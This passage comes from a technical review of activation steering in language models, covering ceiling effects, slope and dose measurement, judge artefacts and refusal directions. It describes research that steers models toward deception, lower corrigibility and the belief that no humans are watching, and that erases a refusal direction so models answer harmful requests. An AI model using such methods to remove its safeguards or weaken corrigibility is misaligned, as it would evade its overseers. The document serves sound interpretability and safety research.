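The shift may still matter under a different prompt. If the effects of the prompt and steering on the logit difference add, a prompt that lowers it by 6.9 would bring the unsteered model down to 50% but the steered model only to 88%. A logit gain near the ceiling is therefore best treated as a prediction that steering will have a visible effect on harder prompts, which the experimenter can test by measuring again with such a prompt.

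Logit differences can also keep changing after the text has stopped making sense. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts showed no meaningful shift at the usual strengths. A coefficient of 8 almost always shifted the logit difference, but the completions were often incoherent or off-topic. Because the logit difference has no upper limit, a coefficient this large looks successful by that measure. Tan and colleagues kept their coefficients at 1.5 or below and found similar overall trends when they calculated the slope over other ranges.

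### How a one-sided curve gets a good slope

The slope has a blind spot of its own, which comes from fitting one line to both signs of the coefficient. The squares of the seven coefficients add up to 7, so the least-squares formula reduces to

k = (1/7) × Σ a·m(a)

where m(a) is the mean logit difference at coefficient a. The unsteered score is multiplied by zero, so it has no influence on the slope. The other six scores enter only as differences between opposite doses, such as m(1) − m(−1). Whether such a difference comes from a rise above the baseline or a fall below it makes no difference to k.

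The following invented example has three vectors, all tested on a model with a baseline logit difference of 4, which is a probability of 98.2% on a single question:

| Coefficient | Works in both directions | Works only downwards | Lowers the trait either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| −1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| +0.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
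| +1.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| +1.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| **Fitted slope** | **1.0** | **1.0** | **1.0** |

When each half of the curve is straight, the fitted slope is the average of the two halves' slopes. The vector that works only downwards has a slope of 2 below zero and 0 above it, so its fitted slope is 1. Checking the fit gives only a weak warning, since the line still explains 79% of the variation in that vector's scores.

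This may be why corrigibility counts as highly steerable in Tan and colleagues' results. Their dataset on accepting neutral changes of goal had a high median slope, while Anderson and colleagues, who reversed the labels, found that corrigibility fell more readily than it rose. A steep lower half and a nearly flat upper half would fit both results. This is an inference, and there is some evidence against it for one of the two models, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. In Panickssery and colleagues' tests on that model, corrigibility rose and fell by nearly equal amounts in log-odds. The baseline there was only 0.64, so a flat upper half is more plausible in models that start out more corrigible. Fitting a separate slope to each sign would test this with the existing measurements.

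### Inputs that move the wrong way

A dataset can also have a low slope, regardless of headroom, because its questions respond in opposite directions. Tan and colleagues calculated a slope for each question and found a wide spread in every dataset, including negative values. The corrigibility slopes formed a single cluster, while slopes in datasets with low medians, such as myopic reward, more often formed two. In some of these datasets one cluster was negative, which explains how a vector could move almost half the questions the wrong way.

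The position of the answer is part of the explanation. The researchers had balanced the letters when building the vectors, but the slope still depended on whether the matching answer was A or B. Corrigibility was easier to steer when the matching answer was B, while a dataset about the model's awareness of being a language model was easier to steer when it was A. In datasets with yes-or-no answers, the slope also depended on which word matched the behaviour.

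This differs from an ordinary preference for one letter, which adds a constant to the logit difference that calibration can subtract. Suppose the slope is 2 when the matching answer is B and −1 when it is A. The average slope is 0.5, but half the questions move the wrong way, and subtracting a constant from every score changes neither slope. Answer position and wording explained much of the variance between questions in some datasets, but in others they left most of it unexplained.

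Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked more closely at these failures in Llama 2, using 36 of the model-written datasets. They steered at a single coefficient of +1 and measured the effect size, m(1) − m(0), which was negative on about a third of questions overall and on 3% to 50% of questions in individual datasets. They also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with added instructions or worked examples. None was clearly better than the rest, and the effect was still negative on 29% to 43% of questions.

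This effect size depends only on the upper half of the curve. For the three vectors in the table it would be +1, 0 and −1, even though they share a slope. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, ranks datasets by slope and also reports the effect size and the share of questions that moved the wrong way, which allows a partial check for one-sided curves. Across the six datasets with the steepest slopes, the mean effect at +1 was between 2.12 and 3.15, depending on the type of training prompt, and 9.5% to 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way. The top-ranked datasets in Llama 2 therefore responded to upward steering as a group, although these are averages over all six and an individual dataset may not have responded.

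The share of questions moved the wrong way should be reported with the effect size, because it counts a change of −0.01 the same as a change of −3. If the upper half of a curve is flat, the sign for each question depends on tiny changes, and the share can approach 50% without the vector doing any real harm. A question whose logit difference falls from 5 to 4.5 also counts as a failure, though the model would almost always give the same answer.

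Braun and colleagues then asked whether the training activations reveal in advance how well a vector will work. They found two useful signs. One is agreement in direction, measured as the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation difference of each training pair. The other is how well the examples with and without the behaviour separate along the steering direction:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

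Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the two groups along that direction, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. Datasets with higher values on either measure had larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. The thesis's explanation is that when the training pairs point in different directions, much of each difference cancels out in the average, and no single fixed vector represents the behaviour well.

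Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a similar pattern in six newer models and 38 datasets. They divided the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two groups of activations. This ratio correlated at 0.76 with the steerability slope.

Such measures could help diagnose a suspected ceiling because they do not use the test scores. A small effect is more likely to come from a lack of headroom if the training examples separate cleanly, and from a poor vector if they overlap. The idea is still speculative, and *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) gives reason for caution. Across 50 behaviours, it found almost no relation between the size of the activation difference and how strongly the trait appeared in the output (R² = 0.002). However, it did not divide the difference by the spread, so it does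 not directly contradict the other two studies.

### Transfer between prompts

Tan and colleagues also tested whether a vector built under one prompt works under another. One of their behaviours is believing that no humans are watching. They added an instruction telling the model that it believes this, or an instruction telling it the opposite, either as the system prompt or in the user's message. Such instructions move the baseline as well as the setting, so a plain comparison of slopes would mix the quality of the vector with the responsiveness of the new setting. They used a ratio instead, called relative steerability:

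relative steerability = (slope in setting B of the vector built in A) / (slope in setting B of the vector built in B)

A value of 1 means the imported vector works as well as the one built for the setting. The vectors were rescaled to equal length so that one would not appear to transfer better just because it was longer.

The ratio becomes unstable when the slope in the denominator is close to zero. If both true slopes are 0.10 and the denominator is off by 0.05 in either direction, the ratio could come out as 0.67 or 2. If both true slopes are 2, the same error changes the ratio by less than 3%. Tan and colleagues therefore dropped cases with a base slope under 0.25, where they considered the ratio likely to be noise. A slope of 0.25 would move a question centred on 50% only from about 41% to 59% over the whole range of doses. The cut-off is reasonable, but it also removes any setting in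 which the model's response had already flattened, so the results describe only settings that still respond.

Among the remaining cases, transfer was weaker where the unsteered model behaved differently in the two settings. The rank correlation between relative steerability and the difference in baseline logit difference was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. Neither correlation is strong, but Tan and colleagues regard the pattern as a problem because people often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

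A ceiling is probably not the main cause. Both slopes in the ratio come from the same test setting, so a plateau there would flatten both. Vectors built in two settings also had less similar directions the further apart the settings' baselines were, with rank correlations of −0.63 for Llama and −0.86 for Qwen. The ratio does not distinguish an imported vector that is weaker from one that merely needs a larger dose. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) examines this problem for vectors moved from chat to agents.

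### Whether two options predict free text

All of these slopes come from questions with two listed answers, but people mostly use language models to write free text. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) give an example in which the two formats lead to different answers. They told Llama 2 Chat in the system prompt never to let a user change it, and added a corrigibility vector with a coefficient of 2. When they asked it to accept a more formal tone and listed the two answers, the model agreed. When they asked the same question without the list, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. The example has only one sampled answer in each format, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

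Reading only the generated text can also mislead. In another example, Pres and colleagues steered the model towards short-term rewards and asked whether it wanted a car now or a better one in a year. Steering raised the probability of "immediate" as the next word to 0.39, equal to that of the word that led to waiting. Before steering, none of the ten most likely words had been short-sighted. The generated answer was still to wait, so the text alone would suggest that steering had failed, but another random draw could have produced the opposite answer.

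They therefore proposed scoring whole written answers by their likelihood. GPT-4 wrote answers to 50 open-ended questions, both for and against each behaviour, and they measured how steering changed each answer's log-likelihood, after rescaling to make behaviours comparable. To deal with limited headroom, they scored only the 25%, 50% or 75% of answers on which the unsteered model showed the weakest preference for the behaviour. They also reported promotion and suppression separately.

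In the 25% group, the corrigibility vector lowered the rescaled log-likelihood of the opposing answers by 0.04 and of the matching answers by 0.01. The myopia vector lowered them by 0.05 and 0.02. Scoring by the difference between the two kinds of answer would make both vectors look successful, although neither made the matching answers more likely. The logit difference has the same limitation, since it increases equally whether one option's logit rises or the other's falls.

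Selecting the least likely matching answers and the most likely opposing ones creates a different problem. A vector that merely evened out the model's probabilities would raise the matching answers and lower the opposing ones, and so would appear to work. Random vectors of the same length are a useful control. In Raj's test on two-option questions, they produced an average gain of 0.001, compared with 0.124 for the real steering vectors. Pres and colleagues also caution that the answers, which GPT-4 wrote, may differ from anything Llama would write.

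Tan and colleagues accept that free text is what ultimately matters, but argue that it is hard to score objectively and that earlier studies found it generally agreed with the two-option format. Bhattarai and Alhanai also cite that agreement, while listing the two-option format as a limitation. The argument is only partly convincing. Tan and colleagues observe that an answer usually stays consistent with its opening letter, but this is weak evidence about questions with no letters to choose from. In Raj's tests, sycophancy moved as intended in free text but hallucination did not. Noise in the two-option scores is unlikely to explain the mismatch, because his two-option gains were very stable, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the questions used to choose the settings and new ones.

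The two-option format sometimes misses an effect, as it did with the myopia vector in Panickssery and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 2. The logit difference might have revealed a shift there that the two-option probabilities were too close to zero to show. It could not have helped in Pres and colleagues' corrigibility example, where the vector changed the model's answer to the two-option question but the model still refused in its free-text answer.

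## Fifty behaviours at twenty strengths: saturation and collapse

A logit difference can keep growing after the text has stopped making sense, so a study of high steering strengths has to look at what the model writes. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (later retitled *What Can We Actually Steer?*), Bas and Novak (2025) did this for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, steering at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 to 100 on how strongly they showed the trait, how coherent they were, and how relevant they were to the question.

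The behaviours included typing in capital letters, deceiving the user and impersonating Marie Curie. To build each steering vector, Bas and Novak wrote five prompts that elicit the behaviour and five that elicit its opposite or something neutral, and paired every prompt with 20 questions.

### The rise and fall of the trait score

For most behaviours, the trait score rose at small coefficients, peaked at a low or moderate one and then fell. Coherence and relevance dropped sharply as the coefficient grew and approached zero at the largest values. For a minority of behaviours, mostly formatting and style cues, the trait score kept rising with stronger steering.

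Over all trials, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 when Bas and Novak instead told a model in the prompt to show the behaviour. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, and 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. The coherence average for steering could come from a mix of fluent answers at low strengths and gibberish at high ones, so it doesn't show how coherent a typical steered answer was.

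The behaviours also differed by category:

| Category | Curve in the dose sweep | Mean trait score, steered | Mean trait score, prompted Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Lower peak, early decline | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | Lower peak, early decline | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes (pirate, vegan advocate) | Among the highest peaks | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Worst overall | 51.4 | 89.1 |

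The second and third columns are hard to reconcile. If personality traits peaked lower than archetypes and declined sooner, they should not average 24 points higher. The paper does not explain this inconsistency, so its ranking of the categories is less reliable than the general shape of the curves.

Missing scores may have affected both columns. Bas and Novak dropped refusals and any answer for which the judge put less than a quarter of its probability on a number. If the judge couldn't score 70 of 100 answers at some high dose, and the other 30 averaged 80, the reported score would be 80. It would be 24 if the unscorable answers counted as zero.

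The sweep also has no unsteered point. It shows how the score changes between coefficients of 1 and 20, but not how much of the trait was present without steering, so readers can't calculate the headroom from it. The paper's claim that steering raised hallucination by more than 60 points compares steering with prompting, not with an unsteered model.

A straight line fits such curves badly. Bas and Novak note that most personas had a negative slope, but a vector can have a negative slope even if it raises the score at low coefficients. For example, a hypothetical vector might raise a score from 20 without steering to 80 at a coefficient of 4, after which the score falls steadily to 0 at a coefficient of 20. A line fitted to coefficients 1 to 20 would have a slope of about −3.4 per unit.

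### Why a curve stops rising

A score can stop rising because it has reached the top of its scale, because the model's response has levelled off, or because the text has broken down. Normally, only a breakdown in the text makes the score fall again.

Refusal curves show how to rule out the first explanation. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) steered two small Qwen3 models towards refusing unsafe requests. The larger model's refusal rate peaked at 90–95%, near the top of the scale. The smaller model's peaked at only 40–77%, depending on the dataset, so it started falling well before it reached the top. Both rates peaked at coefficients of about 0.3 to 0.5 and fell to nearly zero at larger ones.

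If the detector misses cases, the maximum score can be well below 100%. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, counted refusals with a keyword classifier that caught 57.5% of them. If that figure held at every steering strength, a model that refused everything would score about 57.5%, and a measured rise of 10 points would correspond to a true rise of about 17.

Researchers sometimes attribute failed steering to a ceiling effect when the evidence suggests another cause. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models with vectors for general roles such as Skeptic and Peacekeeper, and measured sycophancy on two-option questions. The agreeable roles failed to make Qwen 3 32B more sycophantic, probably because their vectors were weak. Kelkar and colleagues attribute the failure partly to a ceiling effect, since Qwen already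 chose the sycophantic answer 84% of the time. But their main measure, the logit difference, has no ceiling. The same roles also raised it by an average of only 0.03 in Gemma 2 27B, which started at 59.7% and so had far more room to become sycophantic.

To tell a levelled response from broken text, one has to measure the two separately. Xu and colleagues do this with pairs of written answers to the same prompt, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. They treat the probability of each answer as a product of two parts:

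P(favourable) = P(valid answer) × P(favourable | valid answer)

and likewise for the unfavourable one. Dividing one by the other cancels the shared part and leaves the model's preference. Adding them gives what Xu and colleagues call utility, the probability that the model writes a valid answer at all. Utility was highest near zero and declined in both directions, while preference levelled off as described earlier.

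Their explanation is that ordinary text keeps activations within a limited region, and the later layers have learned to process only activations from that region. A small push keeps activations in or near it, but a large one moves them outside, where the later layers process them less and less reliably. If so, the flattening and the breakdown share a cause, and preference may plateau at strengths that already degrade the writing. Separating preference from validity assumes that the two are independent, which may not hold for a trait like hallucination, where showing the trait makes the answer worse.

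### What broken text scores

Bas and Novak's curves fall at high doses, but those of Taimeskhanov and colleagues mostly rise to a plateau and stay there. Much of the difference may come from the judges. Bas and Novak gave theirs a rubric for each trait, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues told theirs to answer yes if the text contained any word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense. A model that kept repeating the word "happiness" could therefore score close to 100% for joy under the second instruction, but might score close to zero under a rubric that asks for a joyful answer.

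On two-option questions, the rate of the target behaviour drifts towards 50% instead when steering breaks the model. Bigelow and colleagues saw this at high steering strengths, even when the prompt contained many examples of the behaviour, which would normally have pushed the rate close to 100%. Kelkar and colleagues marked a setting as degraded when the rate fell to about 50% and the logit difference approached that of random vectors.

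A drift towards 50% looks like success whenever the experimenter wants to move the rate in that direction. If Qwen's sycophancy fell from 84% to 50% because the model's answers no longer depended on the question, the chart would still show a 34-point reduction. The same breakdown would look like a 30-point increase in a behaviour that started at 20%.

Random vectors give an idea of how large this false effect can be. In Kelkar and colleagues' tests on Qwen, ten random vectors at a coefficient of 200 lowered the sycophancy logit difference by 0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91. The effects of the vectors for the three critical roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that average. On Gemma, random vectors lowered the difference by 0.15, and the effects of the critical roles were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond that. The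 Gemma result is therefore much better evidence that the vector's direction mattered.

Removing broken answers before scoring avoids these distortions but creates another. Khan and colleagues discarded any answer that had fewer than five tokens, repeated one token more than 15 times in a row, or was extremely improbable under the unsteered model. At layer 20, this removed about 24% of the rows in their data. The refusal rate then covers only the answers that passed this filter, which may come from prompts on which the vector had less effect.

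Judge errors can also distort scores at low steering strengths. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the score rose early, dipped and rose again. They read the answers and found that the early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. A stricter prompt with examples of near misses removed most of this early rise.

### How theory accounts for the curves

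Bigelow and colleagues' straight line in log-odds depends on the linear representation hypothesis. This treats an activation as a weighted sum of concept directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another:

h = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …

Adding a·dᵢ raises βᵢ by a and leaves the other weights unchanged, so the shift in log-odds does not depend on the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues also assume that the chance of a matching answer equals the model's belief in the concept. They estimate the size of the effect from data because a real steering vector only approximates dᵢ.

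The prediction held for coefficients between −3 and 3 on questions about psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on two sets about nihilism. For traits that the language model already showed more often, such as an interest in science, the correlation between predictions and held-out results was 0.87 instead of 0.98. Correlations tend to shrink when the rates being predicted vary less, so the lower figure does not prove that the predictions are worse near a ceiling, but the evidence for them is weaker there.

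Taimeskhanov and colleagues start from individual words. Their idealised model makes four main assumptions:

- Every token belongs to exactly one concept.
- Each context contains tokens of a single concept, and tokens of that concept are then more likely to come next.
- The logits are a linear function of the context's activation, with no further layers in between.
- Training has reproduced the probabilities in the data perfectly.

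Under these assumptions, adding a·v to the activation adds a·M(z) to the logit of each token z, apart from a constant that all tokens share. M(z) is the average log-probability of z after contexts that show the concept, minus its average after the contrasting ones. It is positive for the concept's own tokens and zero or negative for all others. The steered probabilities are therefore

pₐ(z) = p(z)·exp(a·M(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(a·M(z′))

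where the sum runs over all tokens z′. An invented example with two joyful words shows what this does. Let M be 2 for "happy", 4 for "ecstatic" and 0 for everything else:

| Coefficient | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joyful words | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 31.5% | 25.9% | 57.4% | 42.6% |
| 2 | 13.8% | 83.7% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 97.8% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

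The probability of "happy" rises and then falls because a token gains probability only while its M is above the current average, and steering keeps raising that average. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern. The concept's total probability keeps rising along a tanh curve, which is a rescaled logistic curve, although the dose axis may be stretched unevenly. In the example, the log-odds of a joyful word rise by 2.5, 3.4 and 3.9 over the three steps. They would rise in a straight line if both joyful words had the same M.

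A measured behaviour can thus fall while the concept is still growing. A classifier that looked only for "happy" would record a rise and then a fall, even though the model had not broken down. The table also shows that a ceiling and a collapse can happen together. By a coefficient of 3, the concept has reached 99.9% because the model would say "ecstatic" almost every time.

The cost of steering follows from the same formula. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts real text, as the average of −ln pₐ(z) over the tokens that actually occur. For one context, steering changes it by

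−a·mean(M) + ln Σ p(z)·exp(a·M(z))

For small a, the second term is approximately a·mean(M) + ½a²·Var(M), where Var(M) is the variance of M over the tokens that might come next. The two linear parts cancel because a perfectly trained model is already at the lowest possible cross-entropy, where the curve is flat. This leaves ½a²·Var(M), so doubling a small dose quadruples the damage.

The behaviour's rate at first rises in proportion to the steering strength, while the damage grows with the square of the strength, so weak steering gets the most effect for the damage it does. This advantage shrinks when the rate is near 0% or 100%, because moving it by a given number of percentage points then takes stronger steering and so does more damage.

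At very large doses, the idealised model has no limit except the 100% mark. Real models do, because of the normalisation described earlier. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the final logits as

y(a) = LN(h + a·v + R(a))·Wᵀ

where LN is the normalisation, W converts activations into logits, and R(a) collects everything the later layers do in response to steering. Each of those layers normalises its own input, so R(a) stays bounded however large a becomes. Normalisation ignores overall size, which means one can divide everything inside the brackets by a. Then h/a and R(a)/a shrink to nothing and only the direction of v remains.

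This limit could produce a true ceiling effect even on the logit scale. In models such as Llama 2, whose normalisation only rescales, reversing the steering vector reverses the sign of every limiting logit. If the logit difference tends to +5 at large positive doses, it tends to −5 at large negative ones, whatever the baseline. A model that starts at +3 would then gain 2 in one direction and lose 8 in the other. This probably doesn't fully explain the results for Anderson and colleagues' highly corrigible models, because their doses were far smaller than those at which the output stops depending on the prompt.

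Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B. Most of the tokens they tracked showed the bump, and a few rose throughout. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero in every model and flattened at large doses. Support was weaker for the S-shaped concept curve, a prediction they describe as "more often true than false". Results were cleaner for joy than for lying, and worse when they steered early layers. In some runs, punctuation became the most likely next token over part of the dose range, and the concept score dropped.

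### One dose for everything, or the best dose for each

Because the curves rise and fall, testing a single dose can make a working vector seem to have no effect. In the clearest case, an agent that Pinto steered had a response of 0.995 at a dose of 30 but −0.005 at a dose of 43, by which point the outputs had collapsed.

A dose that is too small has the same result. Khan and colleagues steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits activations into thousands of directions. For each feature, they looked for the smallest of eight doses, from 0.25 to 20, that raised the refusal rate by at least 10 points. At layer 20 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, 88 of 100 features reached that threshold, 23 of them at a dose of 2, 39 at 3, 25 at 5 and one at 10. A test at a dose of 2 alone would have missed 65 of the 88.

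The same grid of doses can also suit one layer and fail at another. At layer 24 of that model, steering produced broken text across so much of the grid that Khan and colleagues left the layer out of their main analysis. At layer 36 of the 9-billion-parameter version, 46 of 100 features never reached the 10-point mark. Khan and colleagues argue that these features are hard to steer rather than inert, because refusal rates dropped substantially at a coefficient of −20. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because −20 is as large as any dose in the grid and may have broken the text. Broken text contains few refusal phrases, so that could also lower the rate.

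The number of examples used to build a vector can also move the peak. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors built from few examples did best at low coefficients, while those built from more examples kept improving at higher ones. They attribute this to larger datasets giving a less noisy direction, which can be applied more strongly before the text breaks down. Comparing the vectors only at a low coefficient would therefore understate the benefit of more data, and comparing them only at a high one could exaggerate it.

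Sweeping the dose avoids missing the peak, but reporting the best score from the sweep overstates success, just as reporting the better of two signs does. If the true score is the same at all 20 doses and each measurement has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the highest of the 20 scores will exceed the true score by about 1.87σ on average. On 50 yes-or-no questions with a true rate of 50%, σ is about 7 points, so the best score would be about 13 points too high on average. Using the same questions at every dose reduces this exaggeration because the errors become correlated. A sharp peak also reduces it because fewer doses have true scores near the maximum.

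Testing on fresh questions removes the bias here too. Kelkar and colleagues chose each coefficient on half of their questions and tested it on the other half, noting that choosing on the test data "would inflate the results". The separation was good but incomplete, because they repeated this with several random splits, and 12–15% of the test questions in each split had also been used for tuning in another.

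Fresh questions don't help if the rule for choosing the coefficient selects for the wrong thing. Kelkar and colleagues picked the coefficient whose effect differed most, in the expected direction, from that of random vectors, without checking whether the text still made sense. For the Pacifist role in Qwen, this rule selected +500, at which the model repeated one phrase about truth over and over, and they had to leave the result out of their main chart. Anderson and colleagues used a rule that stops where performance stops rising, so a single noisy dip can end the search too early.

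Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that it is safer to first find the largest dose that doesn't cause clear degeneration, such as a few tokens receiving nearly all the probability, and then look below it for the strongest effect that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit. Their theory also predicts that the best dose differs between prompts. A broad, low peak in a curve averaged over prompts may therefore consist of many higher, narrower peaks. If so, results at even the best shared dose would understate what the vector can do on each prompt.

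### Setting the dose by its effect

Another approach is to fix the size of the effect and let the steering strength vary. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, needed this to test whether a model can recover when steering pulls it off topic. They asked 38 "explain how" questions while steering with an unrelated feature. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began its answer to a question about probability by discussing body positions, said it had made a mistake, and started again.

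A judge scored each attempt from 0 to 100 for how well it answered the question and avoided the unrelated topic. Without steering, the models averaged between 87.8 and 91.8. For every feature, McKenzie and colleagues then searched for the steering strength at which first attempts averaged 30. Weaker steering would have left the model with nothing to correct, and stronger steering would have left it unable to write a correction.

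In their main experiment, McKenzie and colleagues calibrated the steering strength separately for each feature. Llama 3.3 70B made more than one attempt in 7.4% of its answers, and 3.8% of all answers contained a correction that improved the score. When they applied the same strength to every feature, the two figures reached at most 2.7% and 1.0% across ten strengths, because a common strength produced gibberish with some features and had hardly any effect with others. Each strength had only about 226 answers, so 2.7% is about six answers and 1.0% about two. These small counts make the exact peaks uncertain, but the drop in repeated attempts is too large to be explained by sampling error.

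McKenzie and colleagues report that first attempts were mostly either on topic or completely derailed, so a mean of 30 does not imply that a typical answer scored 30. If a third of the answers score 90 and the rest score 0, the mean is 30 but no answer scores close to that. In that case, a slightly larger dose mainly raises the share of derailed answers, while the scores within each group stay about the same.

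Two clusters also make the target hard to hit, because the mean takes more answers to estimate. In this example the scores have a standard deviation of about 42, so estimating the mean to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 280 answers. If the scores clustered around 30 with a standard deviation of 10, about 16 would be enough. McKenzie and colleagues used a search method designed for noisy measurements, and first attempts in the main Llama 3.3 70B experiment averaged 26.3.

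A score near 0 also doesn't show how an answer failed. A fluent essay on cookery and a string of repeated words both fail to explain how to organise a closet, and the judge's instructions count even nonsense as an attempt. Two features calibrated to 30 may therefore be at different stages, with one changing the subject and the other making the text incoherent.

The clusters also affect the measure of recovery. An answer that starts at 90 has almost no room to improve. When an answer restarts from 0, a correction can only raise the score or leave it unchanged, so random variation in the judge's grades would count as improvement but never as decline.

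## Refusal: near 100% on some prompts and near 0% on others

A safety-trained chat model refuses most harmful requests and few harmless ones, so its baseline refusal rate depends mainly on which prompts the experimenter picks. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), unsteered Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.4% of 313 harmful requests, so steering could raise that rate by at most 2.6 points. On harmless questions, the model's refusal rate would start near zero and could rise by almost 100 points.

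### Separate prompts for each direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested whether steering could reduce refusals on harmful prompts, which models usually refuse, and increase them on harmless prompts, which models usually answer. They found one refusal direction in the activations of each of 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. They erased that direction while the model answered 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, and added it while the model answered 100 harmless requests from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

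The unsteered models refused nearly all the harmful requests. Erasing the direction removed most of these refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. The paper shows the rates before and after only as bars, so readers can see that the changes were large but can't read the rates precisely enough to convert them to log-odds. Near 0% and 100%, a few answers change the log-odds a lot. For example, the difference between 97 and 99 refusals out of 100 is 1.1 in log-odds.

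The split gives both tests plenty of room for change, but it can't show whether refusal is easier to raise or to lower, because the tests differ in both the prompts and the operation. Arditi and colleagues also filtered the prompts they used to build and select the direction by baseline refusal, measured in log-odds, so the direction comes from clear cases. This design provides little evidence about requests that a model refuses about half the time, which have the most room to move both ways.

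Later studies keep the split between prompts that models normally refuse and prompts they accept. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) tests whether steering induces refusal on control prompts that the models otherwise accept. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) again uses 100 Alpaca prompts, and the researchers got nearly the same results on another 100.

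When a study steers in both directions on the same prompts, the baseline again affects the result. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter chat models on two-option refusal questions. Steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering towards it in all three models. They suggest that safety training had already pushed the models towards maximum refusal, leaving more "space" to decrease refusal than to increase it. Panickssery and colleagues' figures for the smallest model support part of this explanation, since steering away from refusal had about twice the effect of steering towards it in percentage points but only 1.3 times the effect in log-odds.

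Ali and colleagues also found that steering had less effect on larger models, and fitted an exponential curve to the decline. The curve has three free parameters and they fitted it to three model sizes, so a close fit is no evidence that the decline is exponential. They measured the effect as a change in probability, so different baselines could have produced some of the decline. Lowering the log-odds by 1 reduces a baseline of 75% by 23 percentage points, but a baseline of 90% by only 13.

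Some harmful prompts leave room for more refusal because the model answers them. In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks, and revised them until further changes no longer made Qwen3.5-4B-Base give noticeably more harmful answers. On the final set, 90.3% of the model's answers were harmful. Prompts like these test added refusal where it would be useful, unlike Alpaca requests, where refusal is a nuisance. However, this baseline is for the model they used to revise the requests, and another model may refuse far more of them.

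*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 harmful and 100 harmless test prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refuses 50 of each. Both refusal rates therefore start at 50% and can rise or fall by up to 50 points. However, the 50 prompts in each group that the model already refuses cannot show an increase.

Their accuracy measure, which counts refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones as correct, also starts at 50%. Models that refuse everything and models that refuse nothing both score 50%, so accuracy alone can't distinguish no effect from complete saturation.

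Joad and colleagues built 11 refusal directions from different kinds of request, including harmful, incomplete and impossible ones. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, yet steering along any of them gave nearly the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals. Some of this agreement was likely because they chose the smallest coefficient that produced at least 90% refusal on harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless ones below a limit, so refusal rates on harmful prompts could differ by at most 10 points. The results at lower coefficients are more informative, and there the directions from incomplete or impossible requests approached saturation a little more gradually but followed the same trade-off.

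*C-ΔΘ* (2026) deliberately tunes every method to a similar refusal rate on harmful prompts, then compares how often each one refuses harmless prompts. This avoids ranking methods by small differences near 100%.

### One coefficient, two end states

Harmful and harmless prompts also start at different points along the refusal direction. *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) criticises plain addition because it doesn't account for how much refusal is already present.

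Let s be a prompt's position along the direction, scaled so that the average harmless example lies at 0 and the average harmful example at 1. Adding the vector with coefficient a moves each prompt from s to s + a, which keeps the distance between any two prompts the same. With a coefficient of 0, the model answers a typical harmless prompt, at 0, and refuses a typical harmful one, at 1. A coefficient of 1 moves these prompts to 1 and 2.

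Erasing the direction does bring them together, at the point where the activations have no component along it. Marshall and colleagues object that this point need not mean "no refusal", because typical activations can lie far from zero. Their alternative, affine concept editing, measures position from the average harmless example and moves every prompt to s = a. ("Affine" describes a linear function with a constant added, and here the constant is that reference point.)

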